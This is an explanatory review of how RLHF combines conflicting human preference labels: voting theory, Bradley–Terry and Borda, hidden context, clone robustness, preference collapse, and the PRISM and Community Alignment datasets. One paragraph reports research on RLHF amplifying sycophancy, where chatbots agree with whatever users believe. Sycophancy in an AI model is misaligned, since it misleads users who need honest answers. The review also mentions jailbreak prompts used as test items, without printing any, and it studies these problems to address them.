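# Combining human judgements for AI alignment: open questions of inclusivity, learnability and robustness

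## How human judgements are combined in training

A large language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the model to an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent and well informed but not especially inclined to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. In post-training, they adjust how it behaves. They have no formula for much of what they want at this stage, such as tactful replies or fair summaries of political disputes. But most people can say which of two replies they think is better, so developers pay large numbers of people to make these comparisons, then train the model on the results.

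Training turns thousands of conflicting human judgements into one model, so some step in it has to settle the conflicts, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose. Any procedure that turns many people's judgements into one ranking, score or model is an aggregation rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, was first developed for elections and committees, and in the last few years researchers have begun to apply it to AI training.

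### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes its standard form. A model that has already been trained on example answers generates two or more responses to a prompt. An annotator (a person whose judgements of model outputs are used in training) then marks which of two responses is better. This label is called a pairwise comparison.

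Collecting such labels is slow and expensive. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a smaller contract with a data vendor as costing about half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over some six weeks and a good part of the early batches discarded. Developers also want comparisons between responses from the model they are currently training, or a closely related one, so old labels become less useful. Many interfaces ask annotators for more than a simple choice. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but the developers reduced the answers to a binary signal before training, as is common, which removed information about how strongly annotators felt. The label is also only relative, so the preferred response may be wrong if the other was worse.

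The next step is to fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If response $y$ to prompt $x$ has reward $r(x,y)$, the chance that an annotator prefers it to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

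Only the difference in reward matters. Equal rewards mean a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that 73% of comparisons go to the better response, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Fitting the reward model consists in choosing its parameters $\theta$ so as to make the labels in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as probable as possible, which comes to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\left(1+e^{-(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-))}\right)$$

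where $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the other one. A comparison adds almost nothing to the sum if the reward model already scores the preferred response much higher, and a good deal if it has the order backwards. The formula has no place for who the annotator was.

Last comes the reinforcement learning itself. The developer now treats the language model as a policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and adjusts it to maximise

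$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The developer sets $\beta$, and a larger value means a weaker penalty. If the optimisation fully succeeds, the new policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$.

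Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, and the starting model produces the two equally often. The Bradley–Terry fit puts A's reward 0.85 above B's. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives A 70% of the time, matching the vote. With $\beta = 5$, the odds of A over B rise to about 69 to 1, so the model almost never gives B, even though 30 annotators preferred it. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can grow when a model is trained on that reward.

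Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its objective has the same optimum, so it resolves disagreements in the same way.

### Where human labels enter today

Developers in 2026 have several other sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses two of them alongside RLHF. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution, and the result serves as the reward. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have another language model grade each response against it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a related method, constitutional AI, in which a language model receives a set of written principles and two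 responses, and its probability of picking each one serves as a training label in place of a human's.

Developers still use human comparisons in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Google's summary of Gemini's training data (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list human-preference data among the post-training material. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

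Comparisons are most useful for questions with no right answer to check, which are also the questions people disagree on most. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, gives the examples of which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder.

The newer methods shift the problem of combining judgements to other decisions, such as what to write in the rubric or the constitution. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is the product of combining preferences over principles, which someone must then weigh when they conflict. Even with a perfect check of a mathematical answer, someone must decide what to reward besides correctness, such as length and style, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* mentions. A few people can make these decisions early and quietly, whereas a pool of annotators would at least have left a record of their disagreement.

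### Noise and disagreement

Two labels for the same pair of responses can conflict because of noise or disagreement. With noise, the same person gives different answers at different times because she is tired, clicks carelessly or finds the two responses nearly equal. With disagreement, each person would give the same answer every time, but their answers differ.

In the earlier example, where 70% of labels favour A, every annotator may slightly prefer A and report it 70% of the time, or 70% of annotators may always choose A and 30% always choose B. These cases are indistinguishable with one label per person, since both produce the same 70–30 split. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish them, because a person would repeat her earlier answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) in the first case and always in the second. Real data will contain both inconsistency within annotators and disagreement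 between them.

If labels conflict because of noise around a shared judgement, more labels bring the developer closer to that judgement. If they conflict because people disagree, more labels only measure the size of the two camps more exactly. Someone still has to choose, on behalf of everyone, whether the model should follow the larger camp, alternate, look for a third response that both could accept, or give different users different answers. Using a statistical method to combine the labels involves making this choice, even if nobody states it. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model, for example, is close to using the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

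The standard account of RLHF assumes one true reward that annotators report with noise, so it treats annotators as interchangeable. Halpern and colleagues grant that this has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) distinguish two problems: extending known preferences to new outputs, and deciding how to combine preferences when people differ. They say that RLHF research had attended almost exclusively to the first.

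An odd label is not always a minority opinion. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human preferences, lists reasons why a label may not express what its author prefers: fatigue over a long session, mood, the examples that came just before, or a deliberate attempt to steer the result. Counting a tired annotator's misclick does not include anyone's view. But cleaning the data is also risky. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether "correcting" labels for such effects could discard real information or give a developer an excuse to remove inconvenient feedback.

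### What voting theory rules out

When the task is collective choice, the rule used matters a great deal. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting rules can pick three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked Pairs uses the head-to-head majorities. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Ranked Pairs drops the narrowest victory,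 A's over B, and B wins.

One might hope that a better rule would end the argument. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that none can, if "better" means satisfying a short list of conditions. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters, each of whom ranks all the alternatives. Arrow asked for a rule such that:

- it works for every possible combination of individual rankings;
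- its output is a complete and transitive ranking, so that if A stands above B and B above C, then A stands above C;
- the order of A and B in the output depends only on how each voter ranks A against B (independence of irrelevant alternatives);
- if every voter ranks A above B, the output does too (unanimity).

The only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the output follows one fixed voter's strict preferences regardless of what the others prefer. The usual response is to relax the third condition, as the Borda count does. In the table, Borda ranks C above B when all three options are on the ballot, but if A withdraws, B beats C by 13 to 10, even though no voter has changed their mind about B or C.

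Arrow's theorem assumes that voters report their rankings honestly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers voters who may lie. It applies to rules that pick a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, accept any rankings, and have at least three alternatives that can win. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking, and the theorem shows that any such rule that is strategyproof is a dictatorship. The Borda count is easy to manipulate in the example. Nine voters hold the order B, C, A. If one of them falsely puts C last, B and C tie at 24 points, and if two of them do, B wins.

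Neither theorem was about language models, and both apply only imperfectly to RLHF. Dai and Fleisig compare RLHF with elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates and a fixed set of voters, and the theory often assumes that every voter ranks every candidate. In RLHF the possible responses are endless, the annotators are a sample (often an unrepresentative one) of the people whom the model will affect, and each annotator sees only a tiny share of the responses. The developer also needs a function that can score new responses, rather than a winner among those already judged.

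Any three responses to one prompt are enough to produce Arrow's conflict, so having an unlimited number of possible responses does not avoid it. Missing comparisons can hide the conflict, however. Suppose annotators with the preferences in the table compare only A with B and B with C. A Bradley–Terry reward model fits both results perfectly, scores A above B above C, and predicts that about 59% of people prefer A to C. The true figure is 35%. The annotators' preferences form a cycle, which the reward model cannot represent, and the data contain no comparisons of A with C that would reveal the error.

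The classical conditions need restating when only a sample of people is asked. Dai and Fleisig restate unanimity to require that if everyone in the population, including people no developer asked, prefers one response to another by more than some margin, the preferred response should score higher by more than that margin. Meeting this condition depends as much on the model's ability to generalise as on the rule. Other classical conditions, such as the one that forbids ties, have no clear counterpart when the output is a score. Halpern and colleagues add that, unlike in elections, users interact with the policy and never with the reward model, and a reward model with all the right properties can still lead to a policy without them.

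Dai and Fleisig think strategic voting is less of a worry when there are very many alternatives and the output is a scoring rule. They cite work on simple classifiers in which about 10% of the annotators had to act together to shift the result substantially. This suggests that a lone annotator with a grudge could do little, but an organised group might still reach 10%, especially in a small pool where that is only a handful of people. The result also may not carry over from classifiers to chatbots. The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking, and Conitzer and colleagues describe a narrower case in which voters gain nothing by misreporting their views. For example, three annotators might privately rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the rule takes the average, the first can report 0 and move the result from 5 to 4, closer to her own view. If it takes the median, the result stays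 at 6 whatever she reports, so an honest rating of 0 would not change it either.

The Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems don't show that public input into AI is hopeless, and Dai and Fleisig call that reading naive. The properties a rule needs depend on its use. For example, Conitzer and colleagues note that protection against people voting several times under false names is essential for an internet vote but pointless for a show of hands in a faculty meeting.

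### Inclusivity, learnability and robustness

Much of what people ask of a rule for combining judgements in training falls under three demands.

Inclusivity is the extent to which the procedure includes the people whose preferences ought to matter and gives them due weight. Suppose a model's users are split equally between two groups. In the first, 80% prefer response A, and in the second, 90% prefer response B, so users overall prefer B by 55% to 45%. If the developer hires annotators through a platform where 80% of workers come from the first group, 66% of the labels will favour A. Although every annotator has an equal say and the labels are counted correctly, the model will learn to favour the response that most users like less. Buying more labels from the same platform will only make the developer more confident in that result.

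A procedure's target is learnable if developers can estimate it from a feasible number of noisy labels, using a model they can train in practice. A rule that needs each person's full ranking of 20 responses requires about 60 well-chosen comparisons from every annotator for every prompt, even if annotators never contradict themselves. Some targets cannot be learned however many labels are collected. For example, a developer may want to avoid responses that please half the public and appal the other half. Halpern and colleagues report that a single comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a public that is indifferent between two responses from one that splits evenly between strong opposing views, because both produce a 50–50 result.

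A method for combining judgements is robust if its result holds up under misreporting, corrupted labels and irrelevant changes in the data. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate irrelevant changes with a group choosing where to eat. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters divide evenly, each floor gets 26% of the first places. Under the rule that the option with the most first places wins, the group now goes to the Indian restaurant, even though nobody's taste in food has changed. The same problem can arise in training data, because a language model asked the same question several times will often produce paraphrases of one answer, and how many of them end up in the dataset is largely accidental.

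Inclusivity, learnability and robustness can conflict. Spreading a fixed budget over more groups of people improves inclusivity, but it leaves fewer labels from each group, which hurts learnability. Opening the process to anyone brings in people no vendor would recruit, but also people who want to rig the result.

### Who is asked, in what form, and how the answers combine

The agenda of Conitzer and colleagues came out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley of voting theorists and AI safety researchers. They argue that the field should deliberately answer the questions about collective choice that developers were answering by default.

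The first question is who gives the input. Ideally, everyone the system affects would, but some people, such as small children, cannot easily be asked and would need others to speak for them. For the rest, a developer could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say. Developers and researchers mostly recruited people through convenient sources, including crowd-work sites like Mechanical Turk and vendors like Scale AI. Another question is whether everyone's input should count equally. Democratic voting rules ignore who cast which ballot, but it isn't obvious that training should. A doctor's judgement of medical advice may deserve more weight, but then someone must decide who qualifies as an expert, and on which prompts.

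Feedback should be natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable in training, but a feedback format can easily meet only two of these criteria. Free-text comments are natural and informative but were hard to train on when the paper appeared. Sorting responses alphabetically would be easy to do and usable in training, but would reveal nothing about what people value. Pairwise comparisons meet all three criteria tolerably well, which partly explains their popularity, but they don't record the strength of a preference or the reasons for it. The paper suggests letting annotators choose their own format and having a language model translate everything into ratings. This would make it easier to take part, but would require trusting the model's translations.

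Conitzer and colleagues sketch several designs that make the rule for combining answers explicit. In the simplest, a jury of annotators ranks the responses to each prompt, a voting rule merges their rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. The developer can then state and defend its choice of rule, but has to pay several people for each prompt instead of one. In another design, a model learns to predict how an individual with given characteristics would rate a response, and the developer combines the predicted ratings of a simulated panel that matches the whole population. This could correct for a skewed pool of annotators like the one in the example above, but only to the extent that the predictions are accurate. It also attributes opinions to people who never took part, based on a few recorded traits.

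All of these designs are for a single model that serves everybody. Conitzer and colleagues consider whether groups with lasting differences should have separate AI systems instead. That may be the easiest answer for matters of taste, but it does not work for a government that needs one system for all its citizens. Several systems with different goals might also come into conflict.

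## One reward model fitted to everyone's labels

In standard RLHF, the developer fits a single Bradley–Terry reward model to all annotators' comparisons. When annotators disagree, the fit determines whose view prevails. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of decision rules learned from data, describes loss functions in general as implicit aggregation rules. A few lines of algebra show why the rule for the Bradley–Terry loss is the Borda count.

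### The Borda count inside the Bradley–Terry fit

Fix one prompt, and suppose the developer has unlimited labels, so that it knows the share $P(y \succ z)$ of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$ for every pair of responses. Suppose too that the reward model can give each response any score at all. If $D$ is the mix of responses in the dataset, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

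At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero. Working it out for $r(y)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $y$ to a randomly drawn alternative. The right side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for $y$. This rate is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

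Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated it for RLHF and showed that it still holds with the small penalty on large rewards that developers often add to the loss. But the identity describes an ideal case. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, and it can even score a response below one that every annotator likes less.

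Five annotators and three responses are enough to show how Borda scoring differs from majority rule.

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others. But B has the most Borda points, with 7 to A's 6 and C's 2. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences puts B's reward about 0.30 above A's and predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when in fact 40% do.

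Now suppose C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, and the developer deletes it. A then beats B by 3 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The three annotators who favour A place B one step below it. With C in between, the two who favour B place A two steps below it, and the Borda count treats the extra step as extra support for B. The extra step would be some evidence of how little those two annotators think of A if C were a quite different response, but it isn't when C is a paraphrase of B. The labels look the same in both cases.

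Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments first take a majority vote on each pair, then train only on the winning label and treat the minority labels as noise. Every comparison then becomes a 100–0 result, and a response's Borda score becomes the share of its head-to-head contests that it wins. Voting theorists call ranking by this share the Copeland rule. It picks A in the example, with or without C. However, it needs several labels per pair and treats a 51–49 result like a 99–1 result. Adding a copy can also change the outcome. In the earlier election with 23 voters, whose majorities form a cycle, each option wins one contest and all three tie. If someone adds a slightly worse copy of B, A and B have two wins each and C still has one.

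When there are only two responses to choose from, the pooled reward model follows the majority, because the Borda winner and the majority winner then coincide. With three or more, pooling can override a majority as well as a minority. Critics often describe the pooled model as majority rule, and *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, calls its result a majoritarian compromise, but these descriptions are reliable only when there are two responses.

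### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes who the annotator is, the criterion she was applying, and her momentary errors of judgement.

They give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 units to the average user, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out.

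Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks responses by their average value to people under one main condition, which is that people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent across responses. Ordinary noise may well meet this condition. The grant example does not, because opinions about that one piece of information vary far more than opinions about the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many labels it has.

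They also show that a response's Borda score equals its average percentile, which is the share of responses a person values less than this one, averaged over people. A response can be at someone's 99th percentile whether it is slightly better than the rest or changes her life. Pooling therefore gives little weight to very strong preferences. That hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a system that followed whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

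Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a spread of possible values in place of a single score. In one version the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and the chance that an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that reliably beats weak alternatives and loses to strong ones gets a narrow spread. One that wins about half its comparisons whatever the opponent gets a wide spread. A second, categorical version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced values, so the spread can have any shape.

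To test the idea, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Merging the halves makes the criterion behind each label hidden context. For each of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer), they paired a safe response with a harmful one. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each model matched annotators' judgements about which of two harmless responses was more helpful. The cautious variants in the table score each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution.

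| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

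Both new models learned a distribution of scores for each response, but they did worse than the standard model until the researchers scored responses cautiously, using the bottom 1% point of each distribution. A harmful answer scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its distribution is wide and its bottom 1% point is low. The researchers tested the reward models only on choosing between fixed pairs of responses, and did not train a chatbot with them.

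Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the method to measure how much hidden context a dataset contains, by computing the share of the variation in value that the response itself explains. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 on the two together. A developer could treat a low figure as a warning that a dataset mixes people or criteria that don't belong together, but couldn't tell from it whether the cause was real disagreement or careless labelling, because both count as hidden context. Cautious scoring suits this experiment because harmlessness ought to work almost as a veto. On a disputed political question, the same scoring would favour whatever nobody much dislikes, which also means favouring some people's preferences over others'.

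### Near-copies of the same answer

A response's Borda score depends on which alternatives are in the dataset, so an accidental surplus of paraphrases can change the ranking. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) formally defines robustness to this problem. A fitting procedure is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance $\delta$, there is a distance $\varepsilon$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one gives the two rewards within $\delta$ of each other and changes no other reward by more than $\delta$. The definition assumes accurate win rates before and after the addition, so it excludes sampling error.

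The standard fit fails this test. In the election with 23 voters, C has the highest Borda score, with an average win rate of 54.3% compared with 52.2% for B. Adding a second copy of B that voters can't tell from the first moves B into first place. C loses to each copy by 13 to 10, so its average win rate falls to 50.7%. Labels between the two copies split evenly, so B's average falls only to 51.4%.

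Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving each response a weight. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the dataset. They then multiply each comparison in the loss by the weights of its two responses. In their example, the space is a square with responses at three corners, which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If someone adds a near-copy beside the third response, those two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two responses have 0.34 and 0.24. The copy's weight comes mostly from the response it duplicates, so the loss hardly changes.

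Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones and illustrate this with a small experiment. A language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, adding near-copies of some descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. Under the weighted fit, the rewards barely changed. Procaccia and colleagues say that the example is synthetic and doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair of responses, whereas in real training data a response often appears in only one comparison.

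The weighted fit would still not put A first in the example with five annotators. If A carries half of the weight and B and C a quarter each, B finishes first as long as it beats C in more than 90% of labels. Under the ordinary fit, the threshold is 80%. The proof assumes that preferences change gradually with the text, so that labels between near-copies split about evenly. This assumption fails when all five annotators notice the same small flaw every time.

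The result also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Two pieces of medical advice that differ only in one digit of a dose may lie very close together in the space, though only one is safe. A correct answer in Welsh may lie far from the same answer in English. An eccentric response gets a large weight simply because it has no neighbours. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method spares developers the work of finding duplicates but still requires them to specify when two responses count as close. Whoever chooses the software that turns text into points makes that decision, which affects whose preferences prevail.

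### From a small majority to a near-certainty

The reward model retains some information about the minority, since a 60–40 split produces a smaller gap in reward than a 90–10 split, but policy training can remove it. If the starting model produces two responses equally often, the fully optimised policy's odds of producing one over the other equal the annotators' odds of preferring it, raised to the power $\beta$.

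| Annotators who prefer A | Policy gives A, β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | nearly 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that researchers typically use settings that correspond to $\beta$ between 10 and 100. In the example with five annotators, $\beta = 10$ would make the policy choose B about 95% of the time, so a small artefact in the scores would determine the policy's choice in nearly every conversation.

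In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form, in which the policy virtually ignores minority preferences, preference collapse. They stress that it can happen even when the reward model represents everyone's preferences perfectly, because the trained policy still depends on the starting model's probabilities. If annotators prefer A to B by 70 to 30, but the starting model produces B nine times as often as A, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy gives A only 21% of the time. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, a small open model, the model's probability of one response relative to the other was mostly close to 0 or 1. They suspect this is because the responses differed in length, since a longer text is almost always less probable.

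Both groups propose ways to keep more variety. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses, chosen so that the best policy matches the reward model's percentages exactly. Without restrictions, this bonus made another small model, OPT-1.3B, produce text that was extremely improbable as English, so they applied it only to responses that the starting model finds plausible. The restricted version reduced their measure of the gap between the policy's choices and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, leaving more than half of the gap in both cases.

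Slocum and colleagues keep the penalty but split it into two parts with separate weights, one for staying close to the starting model and one for variety. At one setting, the policy reproduces the annotators' shares, apart from the starting model's tilt. Their best results came from settings between that one and ordinary training, and quality fell as variety increased further. One explanation they offer is that the labels are noisy. Annotators in the HH-RLHF data disagree 37% of the time, and other researchers think much of that is random error, which sharpening the majority view would remove. A policy that reproduced the shares would also reproduce the errors, so whether sharpening helps or harms depends on why the labels conflict.

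Strong optimisation also magnifies mistakes that most annotators share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study chatbots' tendency to agree with whatever a user seems to believe. To a first approximation, if responses that endorse the user's belief get a higher average reward than those that don't, training makes the model agree more often. They derive the smallest change to the reward, a penalty for agreement, that stops the increase. This approach works for a bias that the developer has already recognised as one.

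### The case for pooling

The pooled reward model still has advantages. It is cheap because a developer can buy one label per pair, needs no information about the annotators, and trains and maintains only one model. It learns the right ranking where people mostly agree, or where their differences amount to even noise around a shared judgement. It is also easier to learn from sparse data than any of the alternatives.

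Its implicit rule, the Borda count, is also respectable. Halpern and colleagues note that it favours responses that many people find acceptable over those that a narrow majority loves and others reject. If C in the example were a truly different response, there would be a decent argument for choosing B, which nobody ranks last, over A, which two of the five rank last. The standard complaint is that the rule rewards blandness. A joke that half the annotators love and half dislike will lose to one that everybody finds mildly funny.

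Pooling does badly on inclusivity. The loss adds up labels, so an annotator who labels a thousand pairs has a hundred times the influence of one who labels ten, and a group's influence depends on how many labels it supplied. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) calls this procedurally unfair, because the training objective disadvantages smaller groups even when their preferences are perfectly consistent. Reweighting the data can correct the balance between groups if the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, but the larger group would still outvote the smaller one wherever they disagree.

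*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, rejects the shared target. It argues that a model trained on a 60–40 preference for direct answers over careful caveats serves the 40% poorly, and that the harm adds up for users in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If 60% of users are in the majority on each of three unrelated matters, only about 22% are in the majority on all three, so most users get a model that goes against their preference on at least one. Halpern and colleagues warn, however, that personalisation may narrow what people see and reinforce what they already believe, which matters most for contested facts and politics.

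Whether compromise is the right target depends on the prompt. If everyone will read the same summary of a political dispute, it should probably be one that few readers reject. The college chatbot doesn't need a compromise, because it can ask a student about money or add one line on grants. When someone requests a weapon, nobody wants an answer halfway between helpful and harmless. Labels for all three prompts could show the same 60–40 split, and a pooled reward model would treat them alike. Someone still has to decide which prompts need one shared answer and, for those, how much weight to give a few people's strong objections over many people's mild preferences.

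## Choosing whom to ask: PRISM and Community Alignment

A pooled reward model combines annotators' labels, so a developer partly determines the outcome by choosing whom to recruit. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the HH-RLHF labels came from only 115 people, 28 of whom supplied most of the comparisons. The public version doesn't link labels to annotators, so outsiders can't check whose views prevailed. Two later datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, do link them.

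| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

For PRISM and Community Alignment, one comparison means one turn in which an annotator judged a set of up to four responses.

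### PRISM: the same models, different panels

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe the older of the two datasets in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid studies, at £9 an hour. In the UK and the US they matched samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies with quotas, so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. The full sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

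Each annotator filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were on the annotator's values, and two were on something people in their community disagree about. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the annotator scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Kirk and colleagues then ranked the 21 models using different subsets of annotators. Palm-2 fell four places when only US annotators counted, llama-7b fell seven places in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. The type of conversation also affected the rankings. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided conversations, while claude-2 did the opposite. People in different places also raise different topics, so the regional shifts don't reflect taste alone. Even random panels of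 100 people disagreed a good deal about which of the top ten models was best.

In another experiment, a small panel picked its favourite model for everyone, and Kirk and colleagues measured how well the choice suited the rest of the sample. Smaller panels more often picked a model that people liked less on average. Panels drawn from one group tended to leave people outside it worse off. In the US sample, models chosen by panels of 100 white people suited the whole population better on average than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size, so a developer who looked only at that average would have preferred the all-white panel, even though non-white people did worse under it. No panel could have pleased everyone, because even the most popular model came first in at most 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared.

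These panels chose among already trained models that newer ones have since replaced. The experiment shows that the choice of panel can change the result, but not how much the result would change if a developer trained a new model on each panel's labels.

### Community Alignment: widening the choice of answers

Annotators cannot express a preference for a kind of response they never see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that generates the candidates writes only secular replies, the labels will not reflect this difference, however carefully the developer recruited annotators.

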